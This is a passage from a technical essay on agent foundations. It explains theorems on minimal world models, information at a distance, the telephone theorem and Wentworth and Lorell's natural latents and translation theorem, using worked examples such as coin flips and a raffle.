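where s here stands for a value of the signal, μ(s) for the posterior it produces, and v(μ) for the best expected utility available to someone with belief μ. The signal matters only through the posteriors it produces and how often it produces them.

Blackwell's results show that the posterior is good enough for every task, but not that an agent has to store it. By his standard, a full record of the three flips is exactly as informative as the number of heads, although it takes more storage. Wentworth's theorem also accounts for how much storage is used, which rules out the full record.

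Wentworth's theorem also needs far fewer tasks than "every decision problem". Simple bets on single states are enough, however many states there are. Two different posteriors assign different probabilities to at least one state, so a ticket that pays $1 if that state occurs, priced between the two probabilities, is worth buying under one posterior but not the other.

### Nearly optimal agents

As in the last section, the agent can halve its storage by remembering only which side of the coin came up more often. It then makes no mistakes when the ticket price is 50 cents and loses an average of 2.2 cents per offer at each of the other two prices. If the three prices are equally likely, it loses about 1.5 cents per offer overall.

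Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, works out how much imperfect performance reveals. In the simplest case, an agent bets at even odds on whether an event will happen. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and 1/2, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the less likely side. The agent's regret δ, the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, is then

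δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the event has an 80% probability, an agent with a regret of 1% picks the wrong side only 1.3% of the time. If the probability is 51%, an agent with the same regret can pick the wrong side about 26% of the time. An agent that performs well must therefore make the distinctions that matter a lot for its bets, but it can be unreliable on the others.

Andrews and Shapiro (2025), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, consider a researcher who reports to readers with different decisions to make and different priors. If everyone agrees on how likely the data are under each value of the target, reporting one exact posterior is as good as publishing all the data, because each reader can adjust it for their own prior. If the researcher reports an approximation instead, Andrews and Shapiro give an upper limit on any reader's expected loss, which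 can be found by considering only choices between two actions. If the readers' decisions are varied enough, some reader could lose that much. An approximation that is harmless for most tasks can therefore cause a large loss on a task that depends on what it leaves out.

### Agents with spare memory or simple tasks

If nothing limits how much the agent stores, only half of Wentworth's proof still applies. An optimal agent with rich tasks must keep enough information to determine the posterior, but it may also keep the order of the flips or anything else. Two such agents could therefore have very different memories. If the agent can look at the data again when the task arrives, it doesn't need to store anything about them.

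Many regulators also face only one simple task. A commenter on the 2025 generalisation objected that a room thermostat regulates the temperature without modelling or learning anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, respond to examples like this by changing what it means to have a model. They assume that time is discrete and nothing is random, but the agent may see only part of its environment. An agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable pairs of agent and environment states that the system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information, although the agent may forget some of what it learns.

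For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 20°C or below and off at 24°C or above, and the temperature changes by one degree per step. Once this cycle is running, the heating is on only when the room is between 20 and 23°C, and off only when it is between 21 and 24°C. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23°C, although the thermostat needs only one bit of memory.

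Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. It has only one state, so the observer attributes a single, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and stress that such beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices. Their theorem applies to all good regulators because it sets no minimum on what a regulator must store.

### Do capable agents need a world model?

An agent that can pursue many long-term goals has a much richer set of tasks than a thermostat. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's behaviour reveals how its environment works. They assume that:

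- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't act at random.
- The probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other.
- For every goal with up to n successive steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

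Their method resembles the ticket prices. To find the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, they give the agent the goal of trying the action n times, after a first move that commits it to getting s′ either at most k times or more than k times. An optimal agent commits to the likelier option, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability. With a probability of 0.3 and 20 attempts, the agent switches to "at most k" when k reaches 6, and 6/20 = 0.3.

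If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and about 0.0105 when n = 5,001. Goals that concern only the next step do not bound the error, because Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probability is.

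They also tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tested, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

These agents "contain" a world model in the sense that someone who knows what the agent would do for every goal can calculate the transition probabilities. But the agent might not use those probabilities to plan, and its policy could be an enormous table that lists an action for each situation and goal. The theorem by Richens and colleagues corresponds to the second half of Wentworth's proof, in which good decisions require the agent to keep certain distinctions. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store as little as possible, so the agent could also store much more.

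In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They consider agents that choose actions deterministically, based only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent is not perfectly optimal, for any failure rate below 100% there is a long enough goal at which it does worse. Small flaws compound over many steps. For example, if an agent's chance of success at each step is 1% below the best possible, its chance of completing 500 steps is less than 1% of the best possible.

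This is a smaller problem for the original theorem than it appears, because Richens and colleagues' proof uses only n fairly simple goals. Lu and colleagues go further by testing each transition separately, which allows for an agent that models some parts of its environment accurately and others poorly. Their test requires the true transition probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows but can't be used to discover an unknown probability.

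Nayebi weakens the requirement in another way, asking only for low average regret over a specified set of tasks. The agent may act at random and may see only part of its environment. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have minimal memories and their regret approaches zero, they must converge on the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to relabelling. As in Wentworth's theorem, no agent has to make distinctions that its tasks never test.

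*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the full state of their environment. The extension requires a failure rate below 1/2, because an agent could toss a coin to achieve half the best possible success rate on either-or goals, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

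Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is limited because its goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know how the hidden states behave. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it doesn't need to know anything about them.

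## Which details of a system still matter far away?

If an agent's tasks determine what it must store, two agents with unrelated tasks have little reason to store the same things. Wentworth's first formal theory of natural abstraction, from 2020, avoids this problem by defining what to predict in terms of distance instead of the agent's task. In this theory, the useful summary of one part of the world is the information that part carries about distant parts.

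If you type "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor make no difference to anything more than a few microns away, except through the numbers they represent. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* also considers an astronomer predicting the path of the sun, who can treat every other star as a point because at that range only its total mass and the position of its centre of mass matter. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the last part of the route without knowing which streets they will take out of San Francisco. They only need to know which highway they will be on and roughly when they will arrive.

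Let X be one part of the system and Y everything outside its neighbourhood. The summary f(X) must satisfy

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)].

This makes f(X) a lossless summary with Y as its target, so by the minimal map theorem, the smallest such summary is the posterior P[Y|X]. Variables close to X don't appear in the condition, because the agent averages over them. An agent that plans needs a stricter version, in which f(X) also predicts how Y would change if somebody intervened on X. Neither version defines "near", which could refer to space, time or steps in a causal network.

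### Why different agents might need the same summary

Physical influences are local, so they can only reach a distant place by passing through everything in between. Noise along the way blurs the details, and chaos can amplify this noise. If billiard balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, a tiny error in the angle of one ball grows with every collision, until nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same.

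A box of gas works the same way. Suppose one person wants to use the gas to push a piston and another to warm a room. Neither can make long-term predictions from the positions of the molecules, because collisions soon make that information useless. Despite their different goals, both need to know the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

This argument is about which information reaches an agent, so it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. It is weaker where little information is lost along the way. Starlight can cross many light-years of nearly empty space almost unchanged, so an agent that sees it still has to choose which details to keep.

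The argument also doesn't guarantee that little information survives. The Topos Institute's slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* give an example in which little does, using the singular values of a covariance matrix. Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern of linear correlation between two sets of variables. The first three are about 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so a single pattern accounts for nearly all of the covariance, though one example can't show how common this is.

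### The telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, people whisper a message down a line, and it usually comes out garbled. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats the physical world this way. For example, to measure a toaster's temperature from across the room, you rely on many layers of air, each of which affects the next.

Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n steps, and suppose that each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. By the data processing inequality,

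I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A quantity that starts out finite, never rises, and never falls below zero must approach a limit. Once it is close, each further step can reduce it only by a tiny amount. Information therefore survives in the long run only if the later steps pass it on almost perfectly.

To see what perfect transmission requires, suppose that one step loses no information about M₀. Someone who knows Mₙ never learns anything more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. If the step loses nothing, the reverse is also true. Anyone who hears both messages must then have the same posterior as someone who hears only one of them, so

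P[M₀ | Mₙ] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁]

for every pair of messages that can occur. The posterior is therefore a conserved quantity: you can calculate it from either message alone, and the two answers always agree. It also carries all the information that either message holds about the original.

Suppose the original message consists of two independent fair bits. Each step copies the first bit exactly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

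| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is correct | Information from the conserved bit | Information from the noisy bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 1 bit | 0.320 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 1 bit | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 1 bit | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 50.6% | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |

After ten steps, the noisy bit still shifts the odds to about 55 to 45, so the posterior depends on it. The smallest exactly lossless summary of the tenth message is therefore both bits, and the same is true after a thousand steps. The noisy bit drops out of the summary only in the limit of infinite distance, leaving the conserved bit.

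Information can also survive without being conserved exactly at any step. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent error of about 1 mm, and then throw the original away. You then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. After ten rounds you have 1,024 strings, and a typical one differs from the original by about 3.2 mm. Their average is off by about 1 mm, and the next round will change it by only about 0.02 mm. The average changes every round, but by less and less, so it carries information about the original length indefinitely.

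Leon Lang, a mathematician who later helped review the theory, commented on the post that the mathematics seemed close to a tautology. He summarised the theorem as showing that the posterior is enough to predict M₀ and that an agent can't keep losing information forever. He suspected that Wentworth wanted to replace the posterior with something like a temperature or an average, but Lang didn't know how to find such quantities in general. He also noted that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed and summarises messages further and further away, rather than providing a single summary of a nearby object that is enough to predict everything distant.

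### Redundancy and resampling

Another limitation is that the conserved quantities depend on the chain. You can surround an object with layers in many ways, and each way might give a different summary. In 2022, Wentworth proposed a definition that doesn't depend on the chain, based on the idea that useful information is redundant. For example, you can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal, but you can't work out the motion of one atom from a patch on the other side of the gear.

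He starts with the actual values of all the variables, picks one variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its probability distribution given all the others. He then repeats this many times. The redundant information is whatever information about the original values remains in the final ones. Redrawing one patch of the gear leaves its rotation speed unchanged, because the other patches determine that speed, but it changes how the patch's atoms jiggle.

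The simplest case is a coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always right, each variable determines the other, so redrawing them never changes the result. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw acts like one step of the noisy bit above. When you redraw the coin and the record in turn, starting with the coin, the tenth value you draw gives about 0.008 bits about the original record.

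Wentworth used this to argue that one summary works for every route. If information survives far along a route, you can compute it from any one of the distant layers. Resampling a variable changes at most one of these layers, so you can still compute the information from the others. Resampling should therefore preserve everything that survives along any route, and distant parts of the system should be independent given all of this information.

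However, statisticians use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, because its results normally stop depending on the starting point. Suppose you have 100 measurements of a stick, each with an error of about 1 mm. In each round, you redraw the length given the measurements, and then the measurements given the length. The length drifts by about 0.14 mm per round, and by about 1.4 mm after 100 rounds. With a million measurements, it drifts by only 0.014 mm in 100 rounds, but enough rounds would still erase the original length. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, no information about the starting values survives forever. Wentworth therefore considered infinitely many variables, and he left open how to take the limits of infinite size and time together.

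### When a small summary has a simple form

Even if distant parts of the world depend on only a few conserved quantities, an agent may need an enormous table to store the probabilities that link them. Wentworth hoped that the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem would provide a more compact form, so that he could compute abstractions in simulated systems and test his hypothesis.

The original theorem is about estimating a quantity θ from independent draws from the same distribution. Usually, a lossless summary has to grow as more data arrive. Under some smoothness conditions, its size can stay fixed only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means that it has the form

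P(x|θ) = h(x) · exp(u(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here h, u and g are fixed functions, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The summary is the sum of g(x) over all the data. For a coin, g(x) can be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the sum is the number of heads. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance, an agent needs only the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. The theorem needs the smoothness conditions because without them an agent could pack any number of measurements into the digits of a single number.

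Wentworth's generalisation allows variables to interact and have different distributions, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. If a lossless summary of D numbers exists, most of the variables must fit the exponential form. If each variable has at most k neighbours, fewer than k²D can be exceptions. For example, with a summary of ten numbers and six neighbours per variable, fewer than 360 variables out of a million could be exceptions.

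The generalised theorem assumes that a small summary exists, so it doesn't show why the world should have one. Wentworth hoped to apply it to the information that survives resampling, but his proof of a necessary step turned out to be wrong. He later estimated an 80% chance that the intended result was itself false.

### The 2023 review

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed review of this work. They turned Wentworth's proof sketches of the telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem into formal proofs, although some technical conditions for the second still needed clarifying. They did not formalise the claims about resampling, and weren't sure that all of them could be proved.

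Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorems concern infinite limits, whereas useful abstractions exist at finite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase that information long before it reached another galaxy. An infinite limit would discard the concept that the theory was supposed to explain. They asked whether there are distinct scales at which particular summaries are useful, or whether one level of detail fades smoothly into the next.

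They also found little theoretical support for several of the main claims. After the resampling result, Wentworth had written that abstractability, the first part of his hypothesis, was basically proven. But the telephone theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If every step in the example above copied both bits perfectly, the theorem would still hold, and the summary would be the whole message. The reviewers thought intuition and everyday examples were better evidence for the hypothesis than the theorems.

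Another problem was that information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to use. An encrypted message can contain all of the original's information and still be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Two agents could therefore hold the same information but be unable to translate between their concepts in practice. The reviewers also noted that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables, and that Wentworth had published no major experiments almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis.

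Wentworth agreed with much of this. He said that finite approximations and the encoding of information had been his main concerns in recent months, and that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. He also conceded that he had been overexcited about abstractability. Examples from physics had led him to assume there would be few conserved quantities, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

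Wentworth defended his informal style because he thought formalising the wrong definitions would waste effort. He had run some small experiments on image-recognition networks, but he wanted to find the right theory quickly, not to produce evidence that would convince others. The reviewers replied that more precision would also help him find the right theory. The failed proof supports their view, but to the extent that the infinite limits were the wrong setting, Wentworth had a point about formalising too early.

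### From infinite limits to natural latents

Adding error terms to the old proofs gave weak results, so Wentworth looked for theorems that applied directly to finite systems. In May 2023 he published the Lightcone Theorem. It concerns a system whose variables start in their usual distribution and are resampled for T steps, with no two neighbours resampled in the same step. Given the starting values, the final values of variables at least 2T links apart are exactly independent, because an influence can travel only one link per step. But the starting values describe the whole system, so they are not a compact summary.

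Wentworth had also begun to work with a different kind of definition in December 2022. It uses the smallest latent that makes the observables conditionally independent of each other, rather than the information that survives over long distances. The independence requirement is called the mediation condition, and it makes sense for as few as two variables.

Wentworth and Lorell combine mediation with redundancy and measure the error in each, so they don't need a limit. Suppose the two observables are the original two-bit message and the message after ten steps, and the latent is the conserved bit. Either message alone determines this bit, so redundancy holds exactly. Once the bit is known, the messages still share 0.008 bits through the noisy bit, so the mediation error is only 0.008 bits. The conserved bit is therefore an approximate natural latent after ten steps, although a lossless summary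 would still have to include both bits.

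## When is one agent's latent guaranteed to be a function of another's?

The conserved bit in the last example can be read from either message, and it explains almost everything the two messages have in common. In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent has these two properties, Bob's latent must determine it, and that this is not guaranteed for any other kind of latent.

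In this set-up, Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of two observables, X1 and X2. Alice explains the observables with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob with a latent Λᴮ. Each latent must account for all of the dependence between X1 and X2, but it can otherwise be anything. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) = 0, for every latent Bob could choose under these rules.

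### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

The mediation error is I(X1; X2|Λ), the information that the observables still share when you know Λ.

A latent Λ′ is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ′ = f₁(X1) = f₂(X2) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Its redundancy errors are H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2). For example, the colour of a bicycle is approximately redundant across small patches of a picture of it, because you can work out the colour from any one patch.

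A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural for two chunks of the gas that are far enough apart. You can estimate the temperature precisely from either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the motion of the molecules in the other.

As an exact example, suppose a raffle hands out tickets in pairs. The two tickets in a pair have the same colour, which is red, green or blue with equal probability, and each ticket has its own random number from 1 to 4. X1 is the first ticket and X2 is the second. Alice's latent is the colour. She can learn it from either ticket, and once she knows it, the number on one ticket gives her no information about the other ticket.

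Bob believes that six machines print the tickets, two for each colour, and that each pair of tickets is equally likely to come from any of the machines. One red machine prints only 1s and 2s on the first ticket, and the other prints only 3s and 4s. Both print any number on the second ticket. The green and blue machines work the same way. Like Alice, Bob gives each of the 48 possible pairs of tickets a probability of 1/48.

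Bob's latent, the machine, mediates because the two tickets are independent given the machine. But it isn't redundant, because the second ticket doesn't show which of two machines printed the pair. The answer to "Are the tickets red?" is redundant, since either ticket is enough to determine it, but it doesn't mediate. If the answer is "no", the tickets still share 1 bit, which is whether they are green or blue.

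### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. The 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe connecting the observables. Anything present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so it must also be in the pipe.

The exact case can be proved by fixing one value of the mediator and computing Λ′ twice, once from X1 and once from X2. The two results always agree because Λ′ is redundant. They are also independent, because X1 and X2 are independent given the mediator. Independent results are certain to agree only if there is just one possible result, so each value of the mediator allows only one value of Λ′.

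Suppose, for instance, that each ticket from one of Bob's machines is red with probability p and green otherwise. Since the tickets are independent given the machine, it prints one red and one green ticket with probability 2p(1 − p). Mixed pairs never occur, so p must be 0 or 1, and each machine prints only one colour.

The theorem also covers more than two observables. If many observables are independent given a latent, any two of them are as well, so the latent determines any variable that is redundant across those two.

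### The approximate version

In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately. The theorem then limits how much uncertainty about Λ′ can remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

Wentworth and Lorell prove their version with diagrams of how the variables depend on one another. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on their work, uses a few lines of algebra instead. An algebraic proof of this kind has two steps.

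First, split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ, X1).

The second part is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing Λ as well as X1 can't increase the average uncertainty.

The first part is the information that X1 gives about Λ′ when you know Λ. It can't exceed the information that X1 gives about Λ′ and X2 together:

I(Λ′; X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2|Λ) + I(X1; Λ′|Λ, X2).

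The final term is at most H(Λ′|X2), because X1 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than remains once X2 is known. Adding the pieces gives the bound.

In the raffle, either ticket shows the colour, so both redundancy errors are zero. The uncertainty that Bob's latent leaves about the colour is then at most its mediation error. For each of these latents, the two are equal:

| Bob's latent | Bits stored | Mediation error | Uncertainty about the colour |
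|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Whether the tickets are red | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The colour | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| The machine | 2.585 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole first ticket | 3.585 | 0 | 0 |

So if Bob loses some of the information about the colour, he leaves at least that much of the dependence between the tickets unexplained.

Neither agent's model contains the other's latent, so it may be unclear what H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) means. The same commentary acknowledges this problem and replies that the proof works almost unchanged with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a particular string. The exact case has a simpler answer. Alice's latent is a function of X1, which also appears in Bob's model, so she can apply her function there. In the approximate case, her latent may contain a little randomness, and the two models don't specify how this is related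 to Bob's latent. The bound holds whatever the relationship between the latents is, because the mediation error depends only on Bob's model and the redundancy errors depend only on Alice's.

### Two batches of 1,000 flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She initially treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The two batches of flips are the observables. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the median of a batch shows which side came up more often.

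The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch nearly does. Both batches usually favour the same side, and by a normal approximation their medians differ only about 1.8% of the time.

The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases are within 0.03 of 1/2. The median has almost a full bit of uncertainty for those coins and almost none for most others, so the average should be about 0.06 bits.

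Wentworth and Lorell's general bound uses the larger redundancy error for both batches, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 is enough. This follows from the inequality above, because the first batch determines its own median exactly:

H(median | bias) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058.

The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is lower still, at about 0.041 bits.

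For variables with discrete values, a bound in bits also limits how often the best guess is wrong. If the remaining entropy is h bits, the best guess is right at least 2^(−h) of the time, so low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which defines "approximately determined" as low conditional entropy, cautions that this might not follow. With the general bound of 0.12 bits, someone who knows the bias can guess the median correctly at least 92% of the time. The sharper bound raises this minimum to 96%, and the actual figure is close to 99%.

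However, the median isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly because both allow precise estimates of the bias. The median accounts for less than 1 bit of this, so its mediation error is about 2.9 bits. The bias nearly determines the median, but two coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time almost always give the same median.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

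If a latent is natural, three corollaries follow from the theorem.

The first is minimality. Because a natural latent is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. In the raffle, the machine and the first ticket are both mediators, and both determine the colour.

The second is maximality. A natural latent determines every redundant variable because it is also a mediator. Anything you can read off either ticket alone, such as whether the tickets are red, is a function of their colour.

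The third is uniqueness. If two latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are isomorphic. This also holds approximately. If all the errors of both latents are at most 0.01 bits, each leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other.

Minimality also connects natural latents to the minimal map theorem. If an agent sees X1 and has to predict X2, the smallest lossless summary of X1 is the posterior P[X2|X1]. This posterior mediates between X1 and X2, so it determines any natural latent. A natural latent also determines the posterior, because X1 gives no more information about X2 given the latent. The two are therefore isomorphic, and the same is true for an agent that sees X2 and has to predict X1. So when an exact natural latent exists, the two agents store the same information, even though they have different data and different targets.

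Information theorists have studied the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable separately since the 1970s. Wyner's common information is the smallest amount of information that a mediator can have about the two observables together. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that each observable determines. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives both definitions. In the raffle, both quantities are 1.585 bits, which is also the mutual information between the tickets.

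The two measures differ if there is no exact natural latent. For example, the coin flip and the record with a 10% error rate from the last section have 0.531 bits of mutual information. Only a constant is a function of each, so their Gács–Körner common information is zero, while their Wyner common information is about 0.873 bits. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) proves exactly when the Gács–Körner measure equals the mutual information, which is also when an exact natural latent exists.

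The two bags of dice from the first section show what can happen without redundancy. Both latents explained the two rolls completely, but a single roll leaves an average of 0.85 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which die Alice drew. The theorem then allows up to 1.7 bits of uncertainty about Alice's die given Bob's latent, which is no restriction because there was only 1 bit to begin with.

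If each observable were a batch of 1,000 rolls, the latent would be very nearly natural. Alice's die A would produce about 500 sixes per batch and her die B about 100, so either batch would identify the die almost perfectly. Bob could no longer use dice C and D, because their predictions would differ from Alice's. Any latent that explained the batches and matched Alice's predictions would have to distinguish die A from die B.

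### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about X1 and X2, and both their latents mediate. The translation theorem is that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" part is minimality. Bob's latent is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob can use X1 itself as his latent. In the raffle, he would explain a pair of tickets by supposing that someone prints the first ticket and then prints a second one to match. X1 always mediates, because once its value is known it is constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and her latent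 mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

For example, if Alice used the machine as her latent and Bob used the second ticket, he would know the colour but not which of two machines printed the pair. Her latent would contain 1 bit that his does not.

In the approximate version, the bounds in the two directions differ slightly. If Alice can guarantee that at most ε bits of uncertainty remain, then each of her redundancy errors is at most ε. Conversely, if each of her redundancy errors is at most ε, she can guarantee only that the remaining uncertainty is at most 2ε bits plus Bob's mediation error.

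Suppose the second ticket has the wrong colour 1% of the time, and Alice uses the colour of the first ticket as her latent. Her latent still mediates exactly, and the first ticket determines it, but the second ticket leaves 0.091 bits of uncertainty about it. Any latent of Bob's that mediates exactly then leaves at most 0.091 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If he uses the second ticket, it leaves exactly that much, so the bound can't be improved in this case.

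Redundancy guarantees a translation even without mediation. But Alice could satisfy redundancy with a constant latent, which is a function of anything Bob might store but contains no information. Mediation rules this out by requiring her latent to account for the whole connection between the observables.

The "only if" part depends on allowing Bob to use a raw observation as his explanation, though few scientists would accept "the first ticket" as a theory of why the second ticket has the same colour. Wentworth and Lorell describe their conditions as the most general ones in the absence of further constraints. If Alice knew that Bob had little memory or preferred simple mechanisms, the guarantee would have to cover fewer cases, and some latents that are not natural might also qualify. The "if" part would still hold under any restriction on Bob.

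The guarantee could be useful to scientists who want their concepts to survive a change of theory. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory makes the same predictions and explains all the dependence between those parts, then the new theory's latents must determine any natural latent of the old one. Scientists can check whether a concept is natural without knowing what the new theory will be. Two people can also communicate by attaching words to natural latents, although they still have to find out which latent each word refers to.

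### What the guarantee does not cover

Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but his need not be a function of hers, because it may contain far more. You can work out the colour from the machine, but not the machine from the colour. Translation in both directions requires his latent to be natural too.

The theorem also guarantees nothing if Bob's latent doesn't mediate. For example, he could predict the raffle perfectly with a table that lists the probability of all 48 pairs. This model has no latent for Alice's colour to correspond to, even though the table lists no mixed pairs.

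Bob's latent can be whatever he remembers between the first observable and the second, even if it doesn't represent a hidden cause. In the first example, Bob predicted die rolls with an urn, and his model didn't include the die's bias. Suppose he watches 1,000 rolls and then predicts the next 1,000. His predictions depend on the first batch only through the urn's contents after that batch, so those contents mediate between the two batches. They must therefore determine, at least approximately, everything that Alice could work out from either batch alone. This is why Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appear in systems that predict one part of the world from another through a bottleneck.

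If Bob has several latents, the theorem applies to all of them together, and no single one has to match Alice's latent. For example, if the colours are numbered 0, 1 and 2, Bob might store a random number U from 0 to 2 and V, the remainder when the colour's number plus U is divided by 3. Together, U and V determine the colour, but neither alone gives any information about it.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find or compute it. In a system as small as the raffle, Alice could go through Bob's six machines and check which colour each one prints. She couldn't do that for a latent with an enormous number of values. Even if she knew the right function, she might be unable to compute it, a problem the 2023 reviewers raised about encrypted messages. Bob could encode the colour in the product of two huge primes, with the smaller prime ending in 1 for red,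 3 for green and 7 for blue. The product determines the colour, but Alice would have to factor it to find out which colour it encodes.

Finding a smallest mediator can also be hard. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, prove that no efficient algorithm can compute Wyner's common information for every table of probabilities, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same is true of the smallest entropy a mediator can have, and even close approximations of either quantity are hard to compute. The result doesn't apply directly to Alice's problem, because she has to translate between two given latents, not search for the smallest one. Its hard cases also don't include tables with an exact natural latent, for which Wyner's common information equals the mutual information.

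Two of the theorem's assumptions are also stronger than they may look. Alice and Bob must agree exactly about the observables, and small disagreements can sometimes matter a lot. The redundancy condition allows very little randomness in Alice's latent, whereas earlier versions of the theory allowed more. However, Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for two observables with finitely many values, whenever an approximate natural latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too, though possibly with larger errors.

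## When does a natural latent exist?

Alice can have her guarantee only if the observables have a natural latent, and most pairs of observables don't have an exact one. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent requires two functions of the observables that are always equal, f₁(X1) = f₂(X2), and that the observables must be independent given this shared value, which is the latent.

### Blocks in a table

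Take a smaller raffle than the one in the last section, with only two colours and only the numbers 1 and 2. This table gives the probability of every pair, with the first ticket in the rows and the second in the columns:

| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Blue 1 | Blue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Red 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Blue 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

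The table has two blocks, with zeros everywhere else. You can work out the block from either the row or the column alone, so the block label is redundant. Within a block, the row gives no information about the column, so the label also mediates. The natural latent is therefore the block label, which is the colour. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, get the same table from three fair bits. Both observables contain the first bit, and each also contains a different one of the other two.

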